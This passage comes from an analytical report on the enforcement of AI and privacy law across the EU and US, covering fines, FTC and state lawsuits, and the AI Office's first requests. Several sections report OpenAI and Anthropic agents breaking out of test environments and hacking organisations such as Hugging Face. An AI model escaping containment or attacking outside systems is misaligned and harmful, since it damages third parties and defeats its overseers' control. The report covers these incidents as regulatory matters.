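The same article fairly describes what authorities achieved without fines. Within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and added an age check. In June 2024 the Irish authority got Meta to pause training on Europeans' public posts for almost a year. That August it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on users' posts, and by September X had agreed to stop permanently. Italy also banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. These measures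 took days or weeks, compared with 19 and 26 months for the Italian fines, so a forecast that counts only fines will miss the fastest part of enforcement. But the measures set no precedent, and other companies learned little from them about what the law requires.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs from websites and social media and sold police forces a tool for searching the photographs by face. Individuals began complaining to the French authority in May 2020, a few months after a newspaper investigation made the company widely known. Campaign groups filed complaints in several countries a year later.

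Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had ignored its order, and the Netherlands imposed a €30.5 million fine in 2024. The fines total €95.7 million, and none of the four authorities has reported receiving any of the money.

Clearview says GDPR doesn't apply to it. It has no office or known assets in the EU, and American courts traditionally refuse to collect another country's penalties. The Dutch authority said it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable, which might make travelling to Europe risky for them. A tribunal cancelled Britain's £7.5 million fine in 2023 for lack of jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025.

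Five authorities reached much the same conclusion about Clearview's database, which makes their legal findings fairly convincing. But once Clearview decided it could ignore the first fine, four more gave it little extra reason to comply.

### Airports, drivers and borrowers

In November 2025, Spain's data protection authority fined the airport operator Aena about €10 million for using facial recognition to identify passengers at eight airports without carrying out a proper impact assessment. In such an assessment, an organisation must show that a risky use of data is necessary and proportionate, so the authority could decide the case mostly from documents. Passengers had volunteered for the scheme, and no data had leaked. Aena said it would go to court.

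Authorities have also begun to enforce GDPR's restriction on decisions made by software alone. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company nearly €500,000 for rejecting credit card applications automatically without adequate explanations. The much larger Dutch fine against Uber followed in 2026.

Neither authority had to prove that the software was biased. Massachusetts did allege bias in its case against the student lender Earnest, which the state's attorney general settled for $2.5 million in July 2025. One of Earnest's models used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. The attorney general said this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that Earnest had never tested its models for such effects. A separate rule automatically rejected applicants without a green card. The state relied on its consumer law and on fair-lending law.

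### False claims about AI

In the United States, the easiest AI cases have concerned advertising. In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Three were against sellers of online-shop schemes that supposedly used AI to earn buyers a passive income. The FTC said two of these schemes had together cost buyers more than $40 million. Another case was against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

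The fifth company, Rytr, sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews. The FTC argued that the tool gave other people the means to deceive, because it could invent details the user had never supplied. It didn't accuse Rytr of lying about its product. Two of the five commissioners voted against the case, partly because the agency had no evidence that anyone had posted a fake review written with the tool. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chair in January 2025. The FTC cancelled the Rytr order in December 2025, after the White House published a plan directing the agency to review orders that might hold back AI.

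The FTC reversed itself because its leadership and policy had changed. No court had ruled against it. A company that settles with a US agency can therefore hope for relief when the administration changes, whereas GDPR fines are almost always paid or contested in court. The reversal was limited, since DoNotPay's order stayed in force and the FTC under Ferguson continued to bring cases over false claims about AI.

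Texas made a similar claim against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general said this figure was probably inaccurate, and the company settled in September 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. It paid nothing but must explain how it calculates any accuracy figures it advertises. A doctor could not have checked the figure by using the product. The attorney general didn't have to measure the true error rate, because consumer law requires companies to have evidence for the numbers they publish.

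### Ten states against OpenAI

In September 2025 the FTC turned to companion chatbots, ordering seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they tested these products for effects on children. It used its power to study industries, which doesn't allow it to impose penalties, though a study can lead to a case. News reports about Meta's chatbot rules and a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide had appeared the month before.

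Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, citing an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University (Rohrer, *Florida sues OpenAI, citing FSU shooting*, 2026). The suit's ten counts combine claims under the state's consumer law with claims for negligence, public nuisance and strict liability (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). Eleven days later, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states (eWeek, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*).

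In July an OpenAI agent hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and in August 15 states began asking questions about it. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI that share lawyers and long identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI claimed ChatGPT was safe when it was not. The states also say that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

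Arizona's complaint against OpenAI applies consumer law to a wide range of conduct. Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* explains that the state alleges deception about safety testing, app-store age ratings and design features that encourage dependence. The state also calls the product unfair, on the grounds that it is addictive and gives unlicensed professional advice, and alleges that OpenAI failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting hacks from consumers. Iowa has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. Idaho mentions "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" (quoted in Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

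These last claims look like the weakest, because consumer law fits a parent who relied on a promise about age-appropriate content much better than a company whose servers were attacked by someone else's AI. The states will have to connect the hacking to something OpenAI told its customers or to an injury those customers suffered.

OpenAI says it has built strong protections for teenagers and that policies should apply to the whole industry. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, so some of the allegations may concern products it has since changed. The states doubt that the new version is much safer.

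Texas filed its own suit on 23 October, seeking to make OpenAI block minors and get new models approved by a court-chosen evaluator. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Attorney General Ken Paxton was running for the US Senate with money from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI. Texas had taken no action over sexual deepfakes made with Musk's chatbot, Grok, while California had opened an investigation.

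Nine of the ten attorneys general now suing are Republicans, and nine of the ten suits came in the three weeks before the November elections. A forecast of state enforcement should therefore take account of the election calendar as well as the harm. The pattern doesn't make the claims wrong, and a Democrat led the 42-state subpoena. The states also have more capacity than their own staff provide, because they have hired private law firms. States often pay such firms a share of the proceeds, so the firms have much the same reason as private class-action lawyers to choose rich defendants.

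The FTC sent demands of more than 50 pages to OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day as the eight suits. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards and marketing (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Both companies had reported that their agents escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Ferguson, who had voted against the Rytr case, still chaired the agency. His vote is compatible with the new inquiry because Rytr concerned what customers might do with a tool, while the inquiry concerns what the companies' own systems did.

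### Fifteen cases compared

The table counts Clearview as one case because the European fines concern the same conduct. Each duration in months is the time from the trigger to the first fine or other outcome.

| Defendant and enforcer | Trigger | Harm alleged | Legal basis | Months | Penalty | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI; France and three other EU countries | Complaints, May 2020 | Secret face database | GDPR | 29 (France) | €95.7m in total | No payment reported |
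| Luka (Replika); Italy | Press reports, Feb 2023 | Risks to children | GDPR | 26 | €5m | No annulment reported |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT); Italy | Press reports and data leak, Mar 2023 | Misuse of personal data | GDPR | 19 | €15m | Annulled |
| Aena; Spain | Unclear | Face scans without a proper assessment | GDPR | Unclear | €10m | Aena said it would appeal |
| Financial company; Hamburg | Probably complaints | Automated credit refusals | GDPR | Unclear | Almost €0.5m | No appeal reported |
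| Uber; Netherlands | Probably drivers' complaints | Automated suspensions | GDPR | Unclear | €825m | Under appeal |
| DoNotPay; FTC | FTC sweep | False claims | FTC Act | Unclear | $193,000 | Order in force |
| Rytr; FTC | FTC sweep | Tool for fake reviews | FTC Act | Unclear | None | FTC cancelled its order |
| Seven chatbot companies; FTC | Press reports and a lawsuit, Aug 2025 | Effects on children | FTC Act (study power) | 1, to the demands | None possible | Study only |
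| Pieces; Texas | State inquiry | False accuracy figures | Consumer law | Unclear | None | Settled |
| Earnest; Massachusetts | State inquiry | Biased lending | Consumer and fair-lending law | Unclear | $2.5m | Settled |
| Character.AI; several states | Wrongful-death suit, 2024 | Child's suicide, privacy | Consumer and privacy law | No outcome yet | None yet | Company bankrupt |
| OpenAI; Florida | News of a shooting, Apr 2025 | Violence, suicide, harm to children | Consumer law, negligence, nuisance | No outcome yet | None yet | In court |
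| OpenAI; eight states, then Texas | News of deaths and hacking | Harm to children, false safety claims, rogue agents | Mostly consumer law | No outcome yet | None yet | In court |
| OpenAI and Anthropic; FTC | News of hacking by AI agents, July 2026 | Possible deception or unfairness | FTC Act | No outcome yet | None yet | Under investigation |

Six of the 15 cases began with news reports, four with a complaint or lawsuit by someone affected, and four with the regulator's own work. The trigger for the Aena case is unclear. The count of four for regulators' own work is probably too high, because US agencies seldom reveal the complaints behind a case. The triggers for the Hamburg and Uber cases are inferred. French drivers' complaints led to two earlier Dutch fines against Uber, and the Hamburg case concerned applicants who had asked why a company rejected them.

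Five cases mainly concern harm to children or vulnerable users, three concern deception, three concern personal data, and three concern automated or discriminatory decisions. Only the FTC's latest inquiry is mainly about security and large-scale risk, although the eight states and Texas also raise these issues.

The five cases about children have produced one fine, against Luka, while all three cases about automated decisions ended in a payment or a fine. These cases are announced at different stages, so the results don't show that discrimination cases are easier to win. Attorneys general announce a lawsuit about children when they file it, before the outcome is known. Regulators usually announce a lending case only once it is over, so the public usually doesn't learn of the unsuccessful ones.

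### What a hand-picked table can't show

The table of known cases does not show how many investigations authorities opened in total. ChatGPT is a rare example where some of the missing investigations are known. The table includes Italy's case but omits the investigations that authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened in 2023. None of these had reached a final decision when the Rome court ruled, and the court noted that other authorities had passed their files to Ireland. A reader who saw only the table might think that investigations of AI companies normally end in a fine.

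The Uber case accounts for most of the European fines in the table, which add up to about €951 million with it and €126 million without it. Its inclusion is debatable, because the software that suspended drivers dates from 2018 and some people wouldn't call it AI.

The cases aren't independent either. OpenAI is a defendant or a target in five of the 15 rows, and the nine suits filed in October 2026 draw on many of the same incidents. These suits are good evidence that attorneys general regard OpenAI as an attractive target, but they provide little evidence of how attorneys general would treat a less famous company. The choice of cases also affects which group is largest. Adding more of the FTC's actions against get-rich-quick schemes would have put deception first.

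### Checking the forecasts

Because most of these cases were public before 2026, those that match a forecast based on older laws give it little support and are less useful than those that contradict it.

The forecast of who would be targeted was fairly accurate. Most cases in the table involve chatbots, children, biometric systems or exaggerated AI claims. Press reports have prompted more cases than expected under GDPR, where complaints usually prompt most cases, but the table favours famous companies, which journalists tend to write about.

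Two results don't fit the forecast. Earnest paid over biased lending in 2025, although bias is hard to prove and few borrowers could have noticed it. But Massachusetts could demand the company's records, and one of the rules the state objected to was written down. Regulators may therefore act against discriminatory software sooner than the early GDPR record suggests, if they are willing to look for it. Hamburg's case fits the forecast better because part of the offence was a missing explanation.

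The FTC also responded surprisingly quickly to rogue agents. It had subpoenaed two companies within about three months of the Hugging Face attack, even though failures inside a test environment are very hard for outsiders to detect. The companies had disclosed the incidents themselves, and one victim was another well-known company. Enforcement can thus follow quickly once somebody reveals a hidden risk, so incident-reporting rules matter more than their modest penalties suggest.

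Only three cases in the table have a clear interval between trigger and fine, and they took 19, 26 and 29 months. If the AI Office moved at that pace from its first formal requests in August 2026, it would issue a fine between March 2028 and January 2029. This fits the earlier forecast of a 60% chance by the end of 2028, although three cases are too few to confirm it.

Italy fined Luka, a small AI company, €5 million under GDPR, which is probably more than the AI Act would allow. Luka doesn't publish its turnover, but if it was €30 million, the AI Act's maximum fine would be €900,000 for a transparency breach and €2.1 million for a prohibited practice.

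The forecasts about payment look too optimistic. About 99% of the €951 million in European fines is unpaid, annulled or being challenged, mainly because of Uber. Clearview has apparently paid nothing, which is worse than the forecast of up to 10% for foreign offenders. Character.AI shows that an American chatbot company can also run out of money before state enforcement ends. Forty attorneys general have now intervened in its bankruptcy to protect users' private conversations, which a buyer might otherwise acquire, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

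OpenAI can afford to pay, so the states' suits should end differently. The nearest precedent is the case of Meta, which 42 attorneys general sued in 2023 over harm to children. Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement in August 2026, after about 34 months. At the same pace, Florida's case would end in April 2029 and the eight states' cases in August 2029. But any one of ten states could settle early, and both sides can use the Meta settlement as a model. There is perhaps a 45% chance that OpenAI will have agreed or been ordered to pay at least one of the states by the end of 2028.

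Florida has also asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards (Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026)). To grant it, a judge would have to use general consumer and injury law, before a trial, to restrict a company whose products hundreds of millions of people use. There is probably about a 5% chance that any of the ten state courts halts OpenAI's development of new models by the end of 2027. Limits on what OpenAI can offer or advertise to minors are much more likely, because the states' evidence is strongest there and Meta has already accepted similar terms.

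## The first months of AI Act enforcement

While US states were suing OpenAI under consumer law, the EU's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act. In its first four months with enforcement powers, the office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies and questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests, but it did not fine any model providers.

Several websites list AI Act fines from early 2026, but they contradict each other and cite no decision. The AI Office could not have issued any of these fines, because it had no power to fine until August 2026. A national fine for a prohibited practice is almost as implausible, because national authorities also lacked investigative powers under the Act until then.

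### Requests to more than 30 companies

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Some accounts put them in September, probably because news coverage such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) appeared on 1 September. An interview published on 26 August effectively rules out September. In it, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

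The Office therefore took about three weeks to send its first formal questions, compared with about seven weeks for the Commission's first request to X under the Digital Services Act.

The requests covered two subjects, and most companies probably received questions about only one. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that these developers had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. They were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

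The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about security and safety. Its questions covered how they protect their computer systems and buildings to stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. In October, Virkkunen added that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

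The copyright requests fit the early GDPR pattern well, because anyone can check whether a company has published a summary. The security questions don't fit it at all, since the public can't know how well a company guards its models, and so complaints would never have led the Office to ask.

The Office titled its letters "Simple request for information", though Mätzler comments that they were not so simple. If a company ignores one, the Commission would first send another request, and only then could it fine the company for not replying, according to Euractiv. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum fine for this at 1% of turnover, which is probably a confusion with a different article of the Act. The text adopted in 2024 sets a 3% ceiling both for model providers that withhold information and for those that break the main rules.

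### Dialogue first

The Office's "first tool of choice" is the technical compliance dialogue rather than the formal request, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In these talks, staff review a provider's risk assessments and safety measures with the company, ask for improvements and answer questions about the rules. The talks began in August 2025, a year before the Office could compel anyone to take part. The Commission wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August" 2026, when the formal powers take effect, and that the Office may use them where dialogue is not enough.

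Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers of advanced models received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them for months. A company can therefore avoid a formal request by cooperating, at least for a while. Signing the Act's code of practice should also help. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and warned other providers, of which Meta is the best known, to expect more requests.

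If talks fail, the Office has stronger powers under the Act. It can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Before taking the later steps, the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" in which, unlike in ordinary talks, the Commission can make any promises the company offers legally binding.

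Ordinary talks can fix a problem within weeks, and a company may be franker when nobody is threatening a fine. But the public never learns what the company admitted or agreed to change. Christoph worries that providers will lose respect for the Office if dialogues produce only vague assurances. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three campaign groups made a similar argument in an open letter to EU leaders, asking the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed.

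So far the AI Office has turned to formal steps sooner than its stated preference suggests. Within weeks of its powers taking effect, it sent formal questions to companies that had ignored its informal ones about copyright. The US health department was far slower to escalate under HIPAA.

### Who can report a breach

The Office also opened three channels for reports from outside. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes the rules for each.

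| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
| Downstream-provider channel | Companies that build AI systems on another firm's model | Breaches by the model's provider | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to the providers the Office supervises | Harmful practices and other violations | Yes |

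A ChatGPT user can use the complaint tool to report that the chatbot doesn't identify itself as AI, but not to report that OpenAI tested the underlying model badly, because the tool excludes the rules for general-purpose models.

Downstream providers can complain about breaches of those rules, but few will want to accuse a supplier they depend on unless they have already decided to leave it. A start-up has to sign its complaint and explain its reasons, and the model provider can see the file when it defends itself. The Commission also keeps the complainant's data for ten years after closing the case.

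The whistleblower tool looks more useful for serious breaches. Employees can report anonymously and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. They are also the most likely to know about a skipped safety test, much as doctors knew about the surplus accounts at the Portuguese hospital.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The inquiry concerns the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's break-ins at three other organisations, all during tests.

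The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, the day before its powers began, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act of the Hugging Face attack. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report that Constantin summarises.

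The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Journalists have called this an investigation since October, but the Commission has described it more cautiously. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

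There is perhaps an 80% chance that the Commission will open formal proceedings against at least one of the two companies by the end of March 2027. The Bloomberg report relies on anonymous sources, but the incidents are public. If the second round of documents is also unsatisfactory, the Commission would find it awkward to drop the matter. The main reason it might hold back is that nobody knows whether the Act applies.

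### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Constantin reports that lawyers have therefore argued that the Act doesn't cover what happened in the laboratories. On this reading, the companies may have broken hacking or data protection laws, but not the AI Act.

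The exclusion is much harder to rely on if the model was already on sale. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the OpenAI incident involved two models, including the company's flagship, Sol. If customers in the EU could already use Sol, OpenAI would have to argue that the version in the test was a separate, unreleased model. That might be true, since laboratories often test versions with some safeguards removed, but it is a narrower defence.

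The Commission can cite Article 55 for models that were still unreleased. The article requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. Some duties clearly begin before release. The Commission says a provider must notify it once the provider knows it is developing such a model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat a model's life as starting with its main training run.

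The companies can answer that Article 55 applies only to a provider whose model is on the market. On this reading, the provider must consider risks left over from development, such as a hidden flaw, but the article does not regulate development itself. Both readings are defensible. The Commission's is better for preventing accidents, but the exclusion is explicit, and a court may be reluctant to let a general duty override it.

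The Act does keep one kind of testing within its scope, testing "in real world conditions", but this would be a weak basis for a case. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. Although the agents acted in the real world, neither company planned to attack anyone.

Models that companies never release are the hardest for the Commission to regulate. The Act's preamble says the rules for models should not apply to purely internal use if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its commercial chatbot might not meet the first condition, and one whose model steals personal data from outsiders might not meet the second. But the preamble only guides interpretation, and no court has decided what "essential" means here.

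Timing is also a problem, because both sets of attacks happened before 2 August 2026, when the power to fine model providers took effect. The duties already applied, but EU law generally forbids a penalty that didn't exist at the time of the offence. The Commission would have a stronger case if it showed that a company's risk assessments or security were still inadequate after that date. Its questions about what the companies have changed since the incidents would help it show this.

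If the Commission brings a case, it will therefore probably concern poor risk assessment or security by a provider with models on the EU market. Stanciuc writes that the people who spoke to Bloomberg described a similar theory, in which the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A case built only on an unreleased model would be much riskier for the Commission.

### Staff in Brussels and in the member states

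Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the office has more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave the European Parliament the same numbers before the enforcement powers took effect. Stan counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, which may well be the same unit at a different time.

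The Office has 40 safety staff and about 30 companies to question, so it has more than one specialist per company. The Dutch data protection authority received 76 complaints per employee in 2022. But checking one advanced model takes far longer than reading a complaint about a shop's camera, and the Digital Omnibus also gives the Office new work, including overseeing AI systems inside Facebook, YouTube and Google Search.

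Christoph notes that a report by the campaign group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That would be about four times the size of the safety unit. Pour Demain favors tougher enforcement and signed the open letter calling for it, but Christoph agrees that the Office lacks the resources for its task.

The Office also has a panel of independent experts, which can advise it or issue a formal alert that allows the Office to evaluate a model directly. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which companies lost control of models, on how far people can still monitor new models, and on AI that helps to improve itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Commission.

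National authorities are further behind. In March, Marcelin found only eight of 27 contact points on the official list. When enforcement began in August, the European Commission was still reminding governments to name authorities and give them enough resources. At least some authorities had started work by 18 November, since governments compared their experiences with market surveillance and prohibited practices at a meeting of the AI Board, where all member states sit (Uuk).

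The ban on "nudification" apps will be an early test of the national authorities. It took effect only on 2 December, so a fine before 2027 is very unlikely. Most small nudification apps use somebody else's model, so national authorities oversee them rather than the AI Office. A victim in a country without a working authority may have nobody to complain to under the Act, though the police or the data protection authority may be able to help.

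The first public action under the ban will more likely be an order to remove a tool than a fine, because many operators will be hard to find. If the tool belongs to a large AI company, the AI Office could get the company to change it through talks, without announcing anything.

### How earlier predictions have done

Researchers began comparing the AI Act with GDPR years before anyone could enforce it. In *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* (2023), Wolff, Lehr and Yoo predicted that the Act would be hard to enforce because it relies on companies to assess their own risks and requires regulators to have a lot of technical knowledge. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung examined whether the Act would spread beyond Europe, as many people thought GDPR had, and expected it to change products sold elsewhere, particularly the high-risk systems of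 large US technology companies. Zhou expected national authorities to enforce the Act as unevenly as they had GDPR.

| Prediction | Record by early December 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment and technical complexity will hamper enforcement (Wolff, Lehr and Yoo) | The Office found two companies' voluntary documents insufficient and has few specialists | Mostly right |
| US companies will change high-risk products worldwide (Siegmann and Anderljung) | The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 | Too early to judge |
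| National differences will make enforcement uneven (Zhou) | One office handles all model providers; national authorities started at very different times | Wrong for models, plausible elsewhere |
| The Office's own requests, not complaints, will start cases against model providers (from GDPR's caseload) | More than 30 companies received requests | Right |
| The first cases will concern obvious omissions by well-known companies (from early GDPR fines) | Copyright requests concern omissions, but the most advanced inquiry concerns hacking | Half right |
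| Companies' own reports will matter less than under GDPR (from GDPR's caseload) | OpenAI's notification preceded the main inquiry | Doubtful |

Wolff, Lehr and Yoo's prediction has the best evidence, though four months is a short time to test it. The open letter to EU leaders makes the same point about self-assessment and calls for the EU to independently check companies' claims about computing power and test results. The Office has the legal power to do this but has not publicly used it.

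Zhou's prediction was wrong for model providers because the Act put one authority in charge of them. Nobody had to work out which country was responsible for OpenAI, the question over which Italy's fine against the company later failed. The Office could also write to companies on three continents in the same week, which no data protection authority did in 2018.

Central enforcement has not been faster at every stage. The AI Office has already taken longer than Austria took to issue its first GDPR fine. It has also been slightly slower than the Commission's Digital Services Act team, which opened formal proceedings against X just under four months after the rules took effect for the largest platforms.

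It's harder to say whether the Office is as proactive as its requests suggest. In May, Christoph proposed a test: an active supervisor would routinely question all the companies that had signed the code of practice, while a reactive one would wait for something to go wrong. The Office questioned many companies at once, but chose those that had ignored its informal questions, and it asked about security only weeks after the hacking became public, so it fits neither description. It may have planned the security questions anyway. Just before the powers began, observers expected it to start with safety and security problems common to all providers (Borak, 2026, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*), but OpenAI had already disclosed the attack by then. A round of security requests in 2027 that doesn't follow an incident would be better evidence that the Office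 looks for problems before they become news.

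## Which AI risks this pattern leaves unaddressed

Under the older laws and in the first AI cases, enforcement mostly began when someone outside the regulator noticed a problem. Harms that outsiders can't notice will probably go unpunished the longest, however serious they are.

### Four tests for early enforcement

The earlier cases suggest four tests that a harm should pass if it is to lead to an early penalty:

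- The victim, or someone close to the victim, can see the harm.
- The regulator can identify particular victims, who can serve as witnesses or receive compensation.
- The regulator can reach the offender, which means finding it and making it pay or change.
- The regulator can prove the breach with evidence it can realistically get.

The first test mostly affects whether a case starts, and the last two affect whether it ends in a penalty. None is a requirement. For example, the student lender Earnest paid over biased lending that few applicants could have noticed. But a harm that fails two or three of the tests is unlikely to produce an early case.

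| Risk | Victim can see it | Victims identifiable | Offender reachable | Breach provable | Early penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about AI products | Usually, after paying | Yes | Usually | Yes | Likely |
| Chatbot harm to children | Often, through parents | Yes | Usually | Yes for false safety claims, harder for causing a death | Likely |
| Sexual deepfakes | Yes, once they circulate | Yes | Often not | Yes | Likely, but often against intermediaries |
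| Biased hiring or credit decisions | Rarely | Only from company records | Yes | Hard without those records | Few, mostly for missing notices |
| Manipulation at scale | Rarely | No | Sometimes | Very hard | Unlikely |
| Misuse of downloadable models | Often | Often | Rarely | Hard to trace | Unlikely |
| Use by public authorities | Sometimes | Usually, from official records | Yes, but some are exempt from fines | If the records come out | Uneven |
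| Catastrophic risks from frontier models | Not in advance | Not in advance | Yes | Easy for a missing document, hard for an inadequate one | Mostly for paperwork |

Manipulation at scale is the risk this pattern addresses least. The AI Act bans manipulative AI only if it materially distorts people's behaviour and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot, and it steers 100,000 of them into a bad loan they would otherwise have refused. Another 500,000 take the loan but would have done so anyway. None of the 600,000 borrowers can tell which group they are in. Comparing users who saw the sales pitch with similar users who didn't would reveal the effect, but usually only the company has the data to do this.

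People harmed with a downloaded model often know they have been harmed, but the offender is often anonymous, and a fake image seldom shows which model made it. The developer that published the model is easier to find but may not have broken any rule. Intermediaries are therefore the most practical target for enforcement, as they were for robocalls.

Public authorities are easy to find but difficult to punish. Both GDPR and the AI Act let each member state decide how far regulators can fine public bodies. Portugal fined a hospital, but some countries exempt public bodies from fines. The AI Act also keeps the register of police and migration systems closed to the public. New York City relies on its agencies to report the AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026), so an agency that doesn't report a tool may also hide it from the public.

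The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how people can be harmed before a regulator imposes a penalty. The tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and its risk-scoring software used nationality as a risk factor. Parents could see that they had lost their benefits, but not how the software had scored them. In December 2021, almost a year after the government had resigned over the affair, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million, which effectively moved money from one part of the state to another.

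### Who complains

Complaints are a poor guide even to harms that people can see. The best evidence comes from US workplaces. *Complaint-driven regulation* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020) cites figures from David Weil and Amanda Pyles (2005) showing that workers' complaints started 78% of federal wage inspections in 2004. Weil and Pyles compared complaints with estimates of how often employers broke the law, and found about 130 overtime violations for every complaint.

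This matters more because complaints don't reliably come from the worst workplaces. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, which covers wage and safety law, found that complaint rates varied greatly between industries but that compliance explained relatively little of the variation. Weil (2010), in *Improving Workplace Conditions through Strategic Enforcement*, adds that workers in many of the worst industries are often the most reluctant to complain. They may fear for their jobs or immigration status, or not know their rights.

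A newer survey measured violations and complaints among the same people. *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (Weil, Costa and Schneider, 2026) found that 38% of US retail and food service workers had experienced a violation. About a quarter of those workers complained to anyone, usually a manager, and only 1.4% of them reported to a state or federal agency, or about five of every 1,000 workers overall. Union members were much more likely to report, which suggests that protection from retaliation matters.

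Combining this rate with GDPR's gives a rough idea of how few violations might end in a fine. If 1.4% of victims complain and 1.2% of complaints lead to a fine, there would be about one fine for every 6,000 victims (0.014 × 0.012 ≈ 0.00017). The two rates come from different laws and continents, and one fine can cover thousands of people, so the result is only an illustration.

Some communities also complain much less than others. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2018), the FTC economist Raval studied nine fraud cases in which the companies' customer databases showed who the victims were. He compared the victims' postcodes with those of people who had complained about the same companies. Complaints ranged from 0.35 per 1,000 victims, in a case with over 12 million victims, to 144 per 1,000, in a business-opportunity scheme that cost people about $2,800 each. The sample includes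 only cases with at least 150 complaints, so it leaves out the frauds that hardly anyone reported.

After controlling for income, education and other factors, Raval estimated that complaints per victim were 61% lower in an entirely Black area than in one with no Black residents. The equivalent difference for Hispanic residents was 43%. The gap remained in cases where victims typically lost over $2,000, so people failing to notice small losses doesn't fully explain it. The data describe neighbourhoods, so we can't tell from them whether the Black or Hispanic victims were the ones who didn't complain.

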